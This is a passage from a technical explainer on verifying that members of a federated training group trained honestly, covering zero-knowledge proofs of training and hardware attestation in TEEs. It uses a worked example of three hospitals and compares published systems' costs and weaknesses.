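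A sum of 2ⁿ products takes n rounds like this, or 20 rounds for a million products. The chance of accepting a false sum is at most μn/q, where μ is the degree of the polynomials and q is the prime. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a 255-bit prime, which keeps this chance below 2⁻²⁴⁸ for every sumcheck it runs.

In the last step, the verifier needs k(3) and l(3) but must not see the lists behind them, so the prover uses a *polynomial commitment*. This lets the prover open a committed list at one random point and prove that the value there is correct. Many provers chain these checks from a network's output back to its input. Each layer's check ends in one claim about the layer before it and one about its own weights, so at the end the verifier only needs openings of commitments. Random masks in the polynomials and commitments keep the exchange from leaking information about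 the data.

### Why proving takes so much longer than training

Many neural networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, after each layer. An ordinary processor can do this very quickly. However, arithmetic modulo a prime q has no negative numbers (−20 is q − 20), so no short equation can test whether a value is below zero. The prover can instead write the input z as a − b, where a·b = 0 and both a and b are small and not negative. For z = −20, the output a is 0 and b is 20. To show that a and b are small, the prover writes them in binary and proves that each digit t satisfies t·(t − 1) = 0. With 16-bit numbers, one ReLU takes more than 30 equations, compared with one for a multiplication.

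Many newer provers use a *lookup* instead. They put every allowed pair of input and output in a public table and prove that each pair in the computation appears there. This takes less computation, but the work still grows with the number of lookups. Rounding causes the same difficulty, since the prover has to return fixed-point numbers to their original precision after multiplying them. Garg and colleagues identify these non-arithmetic steps as a main reason why general-purpose proof systems are impractical for training.

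For each matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two more, one to compute the gradient of the layer's weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. It also reuses the forward pass's intermediate results, so the prover has to commit to those as well as to the gradients.

Larger batches increase the prover's work because each example has its own layer outputs and ReLU signs. In training with differential privacy, the prover must also show that it clipped each example's gradient separately, which requires computing each gradient's norm.

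Xia and colleagues add that GPUs are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. They timed a prover called VeriLoRA on *low-rank adaptation*, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a large model unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving one step took 38 seconds on an input of 64 tokens, which is 5,000 times as long as the step itself, and 253 seconds on 2,048 tokens, which is 11,100 times as long. VeriLoRA's developers had reported a factor of about 1,000.

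Opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds and hardly varied with input length, while opening the intermediate values went from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds as inputs grew longer. Hospitals that fine-tune a shared model could therefore commit to its fixed weights once and reuse the commitment in every round, but they would have to repeat the work on the intermediate values each time. Memory is also a limit. One step for a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens did not fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes and took 327 seconds on one with 80.

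### Folding many steps into one proof

If hospital A takes 1,000 steps in a round, it could send 1,000 proofs, but the others would then have to check them all. *Incrementally verifiable computation* avoids this by relying on the fact that checking a proof is itself a computation, which the prover can also write as equations. At step t, A makes a single proof of two claims:

- The weights after step t follow from the weights after step t − 1 by the agreed rule.
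- A has checked a valid proof that all earlier steps followed the rule.

The proof of step 1,000 therefore shows that every step from the starting weights onward was computed correctly. The verifier checks only the last proof, whose size doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Proving that one has checked a proof takes a lot of computation, mainly when the check includes many hashes. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, one call of the standard hash SHA-256 takes about 7,500 equations, compared with about 75 for Poseidon, a hash designed for proof systems. Many recursive provers use hashes designed for proof systems, which cryptographers have studied for less time than standard hashes.

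Schemes such as Nova reduce the cost by *folding* the equations of two steps into one set of the same size. Suppose one step contains 2·3 = 6 and the next contains 4·5 = 20. The prover commits to the cross term 2·5 + 4·3 = 22, and the verifier picks a random number, say 7. The two equations then become

(2 + 7·4)·(3 + 7·5) = 6 + 7·22 + 7²·20

Both sides equal 1,140. If the prover had claimed 4·5 = 21, the two sides could agree for at most two values of the random number, whatever cross term it had committed to. The prover folds each new step into the running set and fully proves only the final set. At each step it also proves that it folded correctly, which takes much less work than checking a complete proof.

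*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) uses Nova to prove the outputs of a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time. The proof is 1.4 kilobytes and takes 7.9 milliseconds to check, regardless of the sequence's length. Producing it took 16.5 seconds for ten steps, and this time grows in proportion to the number of steps because folding saves work only for the verifier, while the prover still has to process every step.

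### From logistic regression to a federated round

Garg and colleagues built the first practical proof of training for logistic regression, a simple model that predicts yes or no from a weighted sum. Training on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each took about one second. Generating the proof took 3,690 seconds for checks on the data and 518 seconds for the training itself, plus a preparatory phase that they did not time. Verifying it took about 27 seconds, and the proof was just under 350 megabytes.

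The scheme combines two kinds of proof to keep proving efficient. Short algebraic proofs cover the additions and multiplications. For rounding, the prover simulates several parties computing on random-looking pieces of the data, commits to what each party saw, and reveals what a randomly chosen few saw. The data checks don't depend on the model, so a hospital could reuse them when it trains another model on the same records.

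*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to neural networks with Kaizen, a system that makes a sumcheck-based proof for each training step and combines the proofs recursively. For VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, each step on a batch of 16 images took 22 minutes to prove. Checking the proof took 103 milliseconds and its size was 1.36 megabytes, however long the training had run. Liang and colleagues cite slightly different figures from the published version, including 882 seconds for proving and another 218 for commitments. At 22 minutes per step, a hospital with 1,600 scans would need about 37 hours to prove one pass over its data.

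For some algorithms, the prover can show that training was done correctly without replaying it. ZKBoost, by Melissaris and colleagues, does this for XGBoost, a popular algorithm for tables of records that makes predictions with a long series of decision trees. Building a tree means sorting the training records at every branch and comparing possible splits, and each tree depends on the ones before it. The ZKBoost prover instead runs every record through the finished trees, adds up the results from the leaves to the root, and proves that each split was the best one available. It can check the trees in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes exactly when the training algorithm would have produced it. Their fixed-point version of XGBoost came within 1% of the ordinary version's accuracy. The verifier has to take part in the proof, so a hospital can't file the result for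 outsiders to check later.

Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, prove training with differential privacy. For every step, the proof shows that:

- the batch came from the committed dataset
- the client computed, clipped and averaged the gradients correctly
- the noise follows the agreed distribution and comes from a seed that the client could not choose freely
- the new weights follow from the old ones.

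The proofs for successive training steps fold into a single proof of 3 to 4 kilobytes, which takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check. In federated learning, each client proves its own training, and the aggregator or an outside auditor checks the proof before the client's update enters the average.

An older system, Confidential-DPproof, proved a whole private training run at once. Abdolmaleki and colleagues object that a federated client could use too little noise in the early rounds and make up for it later. The final check would pass, but the other members would already have seen the poorly protected updates. Liang and colleagues report that the system also needed 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights and required the auditor to stay online throughout.

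VeriDP's proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples. Xia and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds for one training step of a network with 102,000 weights on a single processor thread. They cite the developers' figures of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example for networks of up to 11.2 million weights, and name memory as the main limit.

*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to an entire federated round, including the clients' local steps and the server's weight update, while a trusted auditor vouches for the input data. An outsider can follow the training from the datasets to the final model without learning anything more about the records or the clients' intermediate models. For LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, one round takes about 150 seconds to prove, and at that rate a hundred rounds would take a little over four hours. The proof for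 a round is 70 kilobytes, while proofs in earlier work with similar proving times were 10 to 15 times as large. *Falafel* also avoids the proof-friendly hashes and relies only on well-understood assumptions.

| Work | What the proof covers | Size of model | Proving time | Checking time and proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | A whole training run | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | 4,208 s | 27 s, under 350 MB |
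| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | All steps so far | 10 million weights | 22 min per step of 16 images | 103 ms, 1.36 MB |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | All steps so far, with privacy noise | 102,000 weights | 10.6 s per step | 2–5 ms, 3–4 kB |
| Bontekoe and colleagues | A federated round | LeNet | 150 s per round | 70 kB |
| VeriLoRA, as measured by Xia and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | 7 and 13 billion weights, mostly fixed | 38–327 s | 12–47 s |

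The proving times come from different machines, so the table is only a rough guide. It suggests that three hospitals could now prove every step for a small network, but the wait would be hard to justify for a network of 10 million weights.

Xia and colleagues discuss reducing the computation by having the trainer commit to its intermediate states during training and prove only a random sample of steps. This would fix the main problem with random audits in a federation, because the hospital would prove a sampled step instead of showing the records. At 10.6 seconds per step, proving 60 sampled steps would take under 11 minutes, compared with almost three hours for 1,000. The chance of detection would be the same as in any random audit, so a single bad step would usually go undetected.

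### A proof about the finished model

Liang and colleagues present zkLLMPoT as a proof of training for large language models, with times of under a minute for models of more than a billion weights. It proves a different statement from the systems above:

*The committed weights, run through the declared architecture on the text S, give the value v under the agreed measure.*

The measure is usually the model's prediction error on the text. The statement doesn't mention a training dataset, a starting model or any training step, and Liang and colleagues say they leave out the backward pass. So Hospital C could download someone else's model, commit to it and pass the check.

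The auditor first fixes the measure and an acceptable range for the result. The trainer then commits to its weights, and the auditor chooses the text only after that. This order gives the proof its value because the trainer can't tune the model to the test or swap in another model afterwards. C's invented 2.0 could pass the entry condition of George and colleagues, which uses the client's own data, but C couldn't prepare for points the auditor picks later. The auditor's test data are public, though, so hospitals would need test records that they are free to share.

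For a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but this is done only once per model. Checking takes under half a second, and the proofs are 17 to 20 megabytes. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by timing individual operations on synthetic inputs, interpolating some of the values and adding them up for each model.

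Because the proof covers a single forward pass, the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. It can support a claim such as "this model reaches the promised accuracy", but it can't show whether C trained in round seven.

### Proving the floating-point arithmetic itself

The systems above all prove fixed-point training, or something close to it, while hospitals normally train in floating point. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. They aim to let governments check the training of the largest language models, for example against a legal limit on computing power.

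The parts of a floating-point number can be written as whole numbers. In the 16-bit format common in training, 6 is 192/128 × 2² and 5 is 160/128 × 2². Their product, 30, is 240/128 × 2⁴. A proof system can check this with two equations on whole numbers, 192·160 = 240·128 and 2 + 2 = 4. Further equations check how the GPU rounds when it adds the product to a running total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

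This is too many to check every operation, so the proposal relies on sampling:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device that the auditor trusts also hashes the traffic between the trainer's machines.
3. The auditor later picks a step and some random entries in the results.
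4. The trainer repeats that step and proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the inputs by the GPU's own rounding rules.

By checking 4,605 random entries, the auditor almost certainly finds a fault that affects at least 1% of a matrix. A fault in a single entry would almost certainly go unnoticed, since the example matrices have over 30 million entries. Freivalds' test would check the whole matrix at once but doesn't tolerate rounding errors, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope that newer versions of sumcheck, which allow a limited error, will eventually replace the sampling. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) also studies interactive proofs for rounded arithmetic.

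Only a few of the proposal's figures come from experiments.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Making results identical to the bit adds 1.6–8.2% to training time | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and 8 GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results adds 1.6–3.3% | Apparently measured with a test program |
| Hashing will add 0.5–1.5% | Projected for better software |
| Total overhead of 2–10% for a model with 405 billion weights | Projected from the smaller model |
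| 90 equations per operation | Estimated, with a possible range of 50 to 150 |
| 2.6 × 10¹³ equations to prove one step at 405 billion weights | Calculated from that estimate |
| A million equations per second on each GPU | Assumed from the speed of existing software |
| A working proof of concept within about 36 months | Forecast |

Dividing the number of equations by the assumed speed gives about seven hours to prove one step on 1,024 GPUs. The projected 2–10% doesn't include this time because it covers only the overhead during training.

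The largest uncertainty is whether the proof can be produced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a backward pass with a million weights or more. This can only be true for native floating-point arithmetic, since Kaizen handled 10 million weights using another form of arithmetic. The team calls the proof the riskiest part of its plan and says that a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign of the protocol. Its measurements support the claim that trainers could feasibly record the evidence, but they don't yet show that anyone can produce the proofs.

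The arithmetic is the most interesting part of the proposal for the three hospitals because it would let them keep their usual training software. The traffic monitoring would not help a hospital that trains on one machine. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a trainer using one machine could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.

### Following the steps or reaching the optimum

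A proof that each training step was computed correctly doesn't stop a trainer from choosing a random seed to influence the model's predictions. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) trained 1,001 models that differed only in their seeds, all of which would pass a proof of correct training, and compared 1,000 of them with the first. By picking the right seed, a trainer could reverse up to 13.4% of the first model's confident predictions (those with a probability outside 0.45 to 0.55).

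Tan and colleagues therefore prove a statement about the result. Let w* be the model with the lowest possible error on the committed data. A model w is in the *ε-vicinity* of the optimum if ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ε, which means that its weights are within a distance ε of the best ones. Nobody needs to know w* to prove this. At the optimum the gradient is zero, so for suitable models a small gradient means that the optimum is close. If the error includes the common penalty (λ/2)·‖w‖², which discourages large weights, then

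‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

Suppose hospital A trains alone with λ = 1. Its total error is (w − 3)²/2 + w²/2, its gradient is 2w − 3, and the best weight is 1.5. At w = 1.2 the gradient is −0.6, so A can prove that its weight is within 0.6 of the optimum. This bound is twice the true distance of 0.3, but the gap shrinks as training brings the gradient closer to zero. In tests by Tan and colleagues, it was usually at most 0.0001 for λ of 0.25 or more.

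The proof needs only the gradient at the final weights, so the work of producing it doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The equations were up to 246 times smaller than those for the whole training run in one form of proof system, and up to 5 times smaller in another. The hospital can train with any software on any GPU, because the proof doesn't cover how the hospital found the weights. The prover tracks an upper and a lower limit for every rounded number, so rounding can make the proven distance larger than the true one but never smaller.

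However, the method needs a convex problem, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Tan and colleagues tested it on logistic regression and support vector machines, both simple classifiers. They note that some neural networks have convex versions, but for ordinary deep networks a small gradient is weak evidence that the model is good. A proof of the steps works for those networks too. Of the two, only a proof of the steps can support a claim of differential privacy, because privacy depends on how the trainer added noise, and that noise moves the model away from the optimum.

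The two statements can conflict for the same hospital. The error in the table has no penalty term, so A's best weight on its own data is 3.

| Case | Proof of the steps | Proof of being near the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the one agreed step and sends 1.2 | Passes | Fails, because 1.2 is far from 3 |
| A solves w·1 = 3 by hand and sends 3.0 | Fails | Passes |
| A tries 1,000 seeds and keeps a model with a bias it likes | Passes | Fails if the bias took the model too far from the optimum |

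The first two rows show why a federation should not demand optimal updates from its members. In federated averaging, each hospital is meant to stop after a few steps. If all three hospitals sent their own best weights, 3, 2 and 2, the average would be 2.333, not the best joint weight of 2.167. The federation should instead require a proof of the steps for each update, and the members can deal with the seed problem by choosing the seed jointly after everyone has committed to their data.

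For the final global model, a proof of being near the optimum makes more sense. Each hospital could prove its gradient on its committed data once, at the end of training. At a weight of 2.167, the gradients of A, B and C are −0.833, 0.667 and 0.167, which sum to zero. At 2.2, the result of C's free-riding, they would sum to 0.2. This sum changes by 6 per unit of weight, so the distance from the optimum is 0.2/6, or about 0.033. If the tolerance for that distance were 0.01, the hospitals would detect a problem but not who caused it.

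That check works only if honest training ends at the joint optimum, which federated averaging doesn't guarantee. If every hospital is honest but takes five steps per round instead of one, the global weight settles at 2.235, further from the optimum than the 2.2 that C's free-riding produced with one step per round. Every proof of the steps would pass, but the final model would fail the check at any tolerance below 0.068.

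## Checking by attested hardware

A hospital whose model is too large for a cryptographic proof can train it in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and send the other members a report signed by the hardware. In published tests, training took about 10% longer this way, whereas a proof multiplies the time by a hundred or more. The hospital's records can stay on site, but the members have to trust the company that made the chip.

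TEEs differ in how much they protect. Arm's TrustZone divides a processor into an ordinary part and a protected part. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks outside attempts to change it, so even the administrator of the physical machine shouldn't be able to read or alter what runs inside.

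### From a hash to a signature

Remote attestation lets a distant party check which program a TEE has loaded. Suppose hospital A wants to check hospital B's machine, and the specification gives the hash m* of the agreed software.

1. B starts the protected virtual machine. Before its operating system runs, a security processor on the chip hashes the firmware, the operating-system kernel, the starting files and the programs. This hash is the *measurement*, m.
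2. A sends B a fresh random number, the challenge.
3. The software inside the virtual machine asks the security processor for a report. It passes on the challenge and can add a short piece of data of its own, u.
4. The security processor signs m, the challenge and u with a key that only the hardware holds.
5. A checks the signature with the chip's public key. A certificate confirms that this key belongs to a genuine chip, and A follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's published root key.
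6. A checks that the challenge is the one it sent, that m equals m*, and that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the certificates.

The measurement in *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of protected machines, covers all the layers in step 1. In the notation of Rizzini and colleagues, where ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, the two calculations are

m = H(code ‖ configuration ‖ starting state)

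q = Sign(sk, m ‖ challenge ‖ u)

H is the hash function, sk is the hardware's secret key and q is the signed report, usually called a *quote*.

Each check prevents a different kind of cheating. Without the challenge, B could start the agreed software once, save the report and reuse it in every later round while running something else. Without the certificates, B could sign the report with a made-up key. If A didn't compare m with m*, it would learn only that B owns a genuine chip.

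The field u lets A rely on B's machine after the check is over. The software can generate a key pair when it starts and put the public key in u. A then knows that a message signed with the matching secret key came from the measured program, unless that key has leaked.

### What the members have to trust

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, a valid report establishes that genuine AMD hardware produced it, that the chip has a certain firmware version, that the virtual machine started with certain bytes, and that the software inside supplied certain data for the report. The report doesn't establish that the code is correct or that nobody has compromised the virtual machine since it started, and it doesn't rule out side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from things like timing or memory traffic.

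According to *TrustMee* (2026), a design for software that checks attestation reports, a verifier accepts a false state only if at least one of five things has failed.

| What must hold | What hospital B could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The hardware isolates the virtual machine | Change the program while it runs |
| The hash and signature schemes are secure | Make a different program with the same hash |
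| The signing keys and certificates are sound | Sign a report for a program it never ran |
| The challenge is fresh | Reuse an old report |
| The list of accepted measurements is right | Run a faulty program that the members approved by mistake |

Security also depends on the verifier's own software. *TrustMee* notes that two widely used checking services rely on large libraries that are written in languages prone to memory errors and run with full privileges on the verifier's machine.

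The manufacturer designs the isolation and also runs the certificate system, so members can't check its honesty from the reports. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE. The fake could join a network without anyone noticing, though this wouldn't necessarily let them read the memory of a TEE already running elsewhere. The risk seems small for three hospitals checking one another, because none is likely to have the manufacturer's help. It would matter more in a federation whose members are in rival countries.

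Honest manufacturers also make mistakes. The same survey describes the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel's processors that left old data in a register. An attacker could exploit it with software alone to extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations.

### Hospital B skips a cleaning step

Even if all five conditions hold, a report made at start-up covers only what the machine loaded. Suppose B's raw file contains its usual point (2, 4) and a second point, (2, 6), from a patient who has withdrawn consent. The specification requires a cleaning program to remove such records before the training program runs. Both programs are in the agreed image.

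B starts the image and passes attestation, then runs the training program on the raw file. The two gradients at w = 1.0 are −4 and −8, averaging −6, so B sends 1.6 instead of 1.4. If each hospital still counts equally, the global weight becomes 1.3 instead of 1.233. The measurement is the same as in an honest run because B loaded the cleaning program, even though B never ran it.

The members could prevent this trick by using a single program that always cleans its input and accepts no other instructions. But federated-learning software normally receives its jobs and data after it has started. Guo and colleagues note that start-up measurements typically leave out the datasets, which may not be available yet. B could also swap its data in round seven without changing the measurement.

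After the start-up check, A usually relies in later rounds on an encrypted connection whose key is in the TEE's memory. If B extracts that key through a side channel, it can send an invented 2.0 that A will believe came from the attested program.

*Run-time attestation* uses the same hardware but requires a new report after each piece of work. The software puts a hash of what it has just done, including its inputs and outputs, in the field u. *Laminator* (2024) did this for a single trainer, with a signed record that linked the hashes of the model, its architecture and the training data. A federation needs many such records that fit together.

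### Exclaves and signed records

VerifiableFL is the February 2026 version of a system that Guo and colleagues first called ExclaveFL. It makes a signed record of every task in every round. Its threat model assumes that any member or group of members may cheat, and that a cheater may control the operating system of its own machine and read everything in a TEE's memory. Guo and colleagues exclude only advanced physical attacks, such as extracting keys from the chip's security processor.

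They therefore propose the *exclave*, an environment that protects its code and data against changes but doesn't keep them secret. This suits a hospital that trains on its own records, since B doesn't need to hide its records from itself. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in the separate security processor.

Current AMD chips don't quite allow this. A protected virtual machine identifies itself to the security processor with a secret key in its own memory, so someone who reads that memory could request reports while posing as the virtual machine. An exclave would instead use a memory page that only it and the security processor can access, which requires a change to AMD's proprietary firmware.

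Each record contains a hash of the code and named hashes of the inputs and outputs. For datasets, the hash is the root of a Merkle tree mixed with a random value, and the storage software checks every block it reads against the tree. If B adds privacy noise of −0.02 in round one, the following records lead from its data to the new model.

| Task | Who runs it | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
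| Cleaning | B | Raw records | Cleaned records |
| Training | B | Global weight 1.0, cleaned records | 1.4 |
| Noise | B | 1.4 | 1.38 |
| Averaging | Server | 1.38 and the results of A and C | The average |
| Model update | Server | The average | The next global model |

The records contain only hashes of these values, so an auditor doesn't need B's data. The auditor first checks each record's signature with the manufacturer's certificates and discards any records that fail. It then links two records whenever an input of one has the same hash as an output of the other. These links form a graph that leads from the final model back through every round to the datasets. The auditor compares this graph with the one that the specification implies.

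| Deviation | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| B changes the training program | A code hash that isn't on the agreed list |
| B makes up a record without the hardware | An invalid signature, and a gap where the record should be |
| Someone changes B's 1.38 to 2.0 on the way to the server | An averaging input that no task produced |
| B skips the noise | A link from averaging straight back to training |
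| The server drops B's update | Only two incoming results instead of three |
| In round two, the server sends C the old weight 1.0 | A link from C's training that skips a round |
| B changes its data after round one | A dataset root that differs from the earlier one |
| B skips the cleaning | A training dataset that the cleaning task never produced |

The cleaning trick that passed the start-up check now fails. B can run the training program on the raw file, but the record will contain the raw file's root, which the auditor won't find among the cleaning program's outputs. The service that stores the records doesn't need to be trustworthy, since altering a record invalidates its signature and withholding one leaves a gap.

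Guo and colleagues define a record as proof that *at least one* run of the code produced this output from these inputs, so B could train many times with different random seeds and submit the result it likes best, unless the members require a jointly chosen seed as a recorded input. The system detects deviations but doesn't prevent them. B can always refuse to produce records, so a federation would have to treat missing records as a failure, even when the cause is a crashed disk.

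Exclaves don't keep their contents secret, so a server that averages plain updates in one can read them. Guo and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation where the updates need protection.

### What the records cost

Guo and colleagues trained six models for ten rounds each, with four clients and one server on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They compared VerifiableFL with the same training in ordinary virtual machines and in protected virtual machines without the detailed records.

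| Model | Clients trained on | Loss of speed, protected machines only | Loss of speed, VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 (language) | One H100 GPU each | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-2 (language) | One H100 GPU each | 4% | under 10% |
| MobileBERT (finding disease names in text) | Ordinary processors | 4% | 5% |
| BERT (finding disease names in text) | Ordinary processors | 4% | 9% |
| VGG9 (images) | Ordinary processors | 4% | 9% |
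| LeNet (images) | Ordinary processors | 7% | 11% |

The headline figure of under 12% is therefore the ceiling for all six models.

Signing adds little to the running time. Creating and signing a record takes about 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of data takes about 0.7 seconds. Most of the extra time comes from giving each task its own virtual machine, because the software has to pack up the model and send it from one machine to the next. For GPT-2, this communication and coordinating the tasks took 17% of the running time. Cleaning each client's text with a classifier that detects abusive language took 257 seconds, about 2% of the training time.

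Auditing is quick. In a test on synthetic records for 100 clients over 1,000 rounds, a virtual machine with four processors checked the signatures and built the graph in about 19 seconds. The records took up 162 megabytes. The test measured the auditor's speed without running a federation of that size, and the other experiments also measured only performance. The claim that the graph exposes cheating therefore rests on the design, which is convincing as long as nobody can forge a signature.

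The largest caveat is that nobody can yet buy an exclave as the paper defines it. Guo and colleagues couldn't change AMD's firmware, so they emulated the exclave's signing feature with a virtual security chip, which is software running at the most privileged level of the same protected virtual machine. They describe the resulting guarantees as slightly weaker. This version keeps the signing key in software, which brings back the kind of secret that exclaves are meant to avoid. The speed measurements should carry over to real hardware, because AMD's security processor also returned a report in under 7 milliseconds.

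### A recorder beside the training

A federation of small devices may not have protected virtual machines. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, which was designed with military and emergency networks in mind. Sentinel runs the training outside the TEE and puts only a recorder inside.

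The developers add instructions to the training program so that it reports its actions to the recorder. The recorder logs the order in which the program's parts run and how it uses the data, weights, gradients and error. At the end of a round, the recorder signs a hash of the log, the update and that round's challenge. The server then checks, for example, that only the training rule changed the weights and that the learning rate and dataset stayed read-only.

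Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, some of which an attacker had hijacked to plant a backdoor. Under Krum, a rule that filters out statistical outliers, the backdoor worked on more than 97% of the inputs that carried the trigger. With Sentinel it worked on none. The attacks either redirected the program or replaced its updates. Sentinel records both actions, so the result is little evidence of how well it stops other attacks.

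Sentinel can run on inexpensive hardware such as a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, but it slows training at least as much as VerifiableFL does. Training took 9% to 20% longer with Sentinel, while memory use rose by less than 1%. The server needed only about 2 to 6 milliseconds to check a report.

Its guarantee is weaker because Zhang and colleagues assume that the server is honest and that the added instructions and the privileged software enforcing them are intact. These assumptions are reasonable for a drone that an enemy has hacked from outside, but not for hospital C, which administers its own computers and could feed the recorder a plausible log of training that never happened. Zhang and colleagues also leave physical attacks to further research.

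### Attestation on GPUs

Hospitals that train large models need the GPU inside the protected area as well. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's GPU protection is now in its third generation and covers Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one unit. NVIDIA says it runs at up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected system.

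Ge and colleagues are less optimistic about the machines that organisations already own. Older GPUs such as the V100, A100 and RTX 4090 have no TEE support. The H100 and H200 do, but they exchange data with the processor through encrypted buffers, and Ge and colleagues say this slows training substantially. Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1% to 4% on H100s, probably because each client used a single GPU and had little data to transfer. A hospital with several GPUs of that generation may see a larger slowdown.

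*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes two reports that a verifier has to check, one from the processor, which identifies the software in the virtual machine, and one from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the checks succeed. Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own service for the processor's report and NVIDIA's for the GPU's. NVIDIA's service compares the GPU's evidence with trusted reference values and returns a signed result.

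The GPU derives its signing key from its firmware measurements and a secret fixed in the chip, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA's root. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the check covers, including whether the signature is valid, the challenge is correct, the certificates are unrevoked, the driver and firmware measurements are approved, and debugging is off. None of the items concerns the training program or the data, so if A checked only this report, it would learn that B has a properly configured GPU but not what B did with it.

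### When a signing key leaks

Attestation depends on a secret inside a machine that the suspected cheater may own. Researchers have extracted signing keys from current platforms. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for auditing private software, cites a physical attack using equipment costing less than a thousand dollars.

Someone with such a key can sign a report for any program and any challenge. Run-time records don't help, because B could sign a record in which the agreed program trained on the cleaned data and produced 2.0, and that record would fit into the auditor's graph. The key doesn't have to come from the machine that B registered. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attacker who breaks its own machine and passes off that machine's output as coming from another organisation's machine. A verifier that accepts any genuine chip of a given type is therefore exposed to every leaked key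 of that type until the manufacturer revokes it.

Evidence from before the leak also loses value. A signature carries no reliable date, and a forger can copy an old challenge from the transcript, so a record that B produces years later could be a recent forgery. Records that the members entered in an append-only transcript before the leak are safer, because the key was still secret then. But it is hard to know when the leak happened, since a hospital that extracts its own key has no reason to announce it. A cryptographic proof doesn't have this weakness, because the prover holds no device key whose leak would allow forgery.

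Designers have several replies:

- *Keep the key out of main memory.* *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel's SGX and TDX hold the attestation key there, where a physical attack can reach it. In AMD's design, only the security processor manages the key.
- *Have a neutral party host the machines.* *Attestable Audit* recommends a cloud provider with no reason to cheat either side and with tightly controlled buildings. This works against hospital B, but B's encrypted records would have to go to the provider.
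- *Require the organisation's endorsement.* *TEE Anchor* adds a confirmation from the organisation that runs the machine. It stops an outsider from posing as B, but does nothing if B is the forger.
- *Register the chips.* NVIDIA's reports include a unique device identifier. If the members fix the list of devices before training, a key stolen from some other machine is useless.

The three hospitals should probably register chips and enter each record's hash in the transcript every round, since both take little work. Neither step protects against a hospital that extracts the key from its own registered machine. For that, the hospitals need a neutral host or evidence that doesn't depend on the hardware.

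### Google's attested training server

Google already uses attested server code to train models for its Gboard keyboard. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, March 2025) announced an earlier version for statistics. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that trains models.

1. Google writes an access policy that contains the training program itself and the hashes of the software that will run it. It publishes the policy in a public, append-only log.
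2. A phone checks that the log contains both the policy and the software of a key service, which runs in TEEs. It then encrypts its training data, ties the data to the policy and uploads them.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to a TEE whose measurement matches the policy.
4. That TEE runs the program, checks the attestation of any other TEEs that share the work, and releases models with privacy noise added.

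Start-up attestation is enough here because Google removed the freedom that hospital B exploited. The policy fixes both the program and the software around it, and no other program can decrypt the data. Outsiders can read the program, rebuild the software from its source and compare the hashes.

The key service also prevents Google from running the training repeatedly to see several noisy versions of the same model. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier. If it went back further, it would release an earlier model again with different noise, and the two versions together would reveal more about the data.

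The new system also improved training. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones in 38 days, while the new one collected data from 17.8 million in about six days and used all of it. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, with a privacy budget (a cap on how much the model can reveal) about a third as large, and measures such as typing speed stayed the same. The system has so far trained models of up to 10 million weights, without GPUs.

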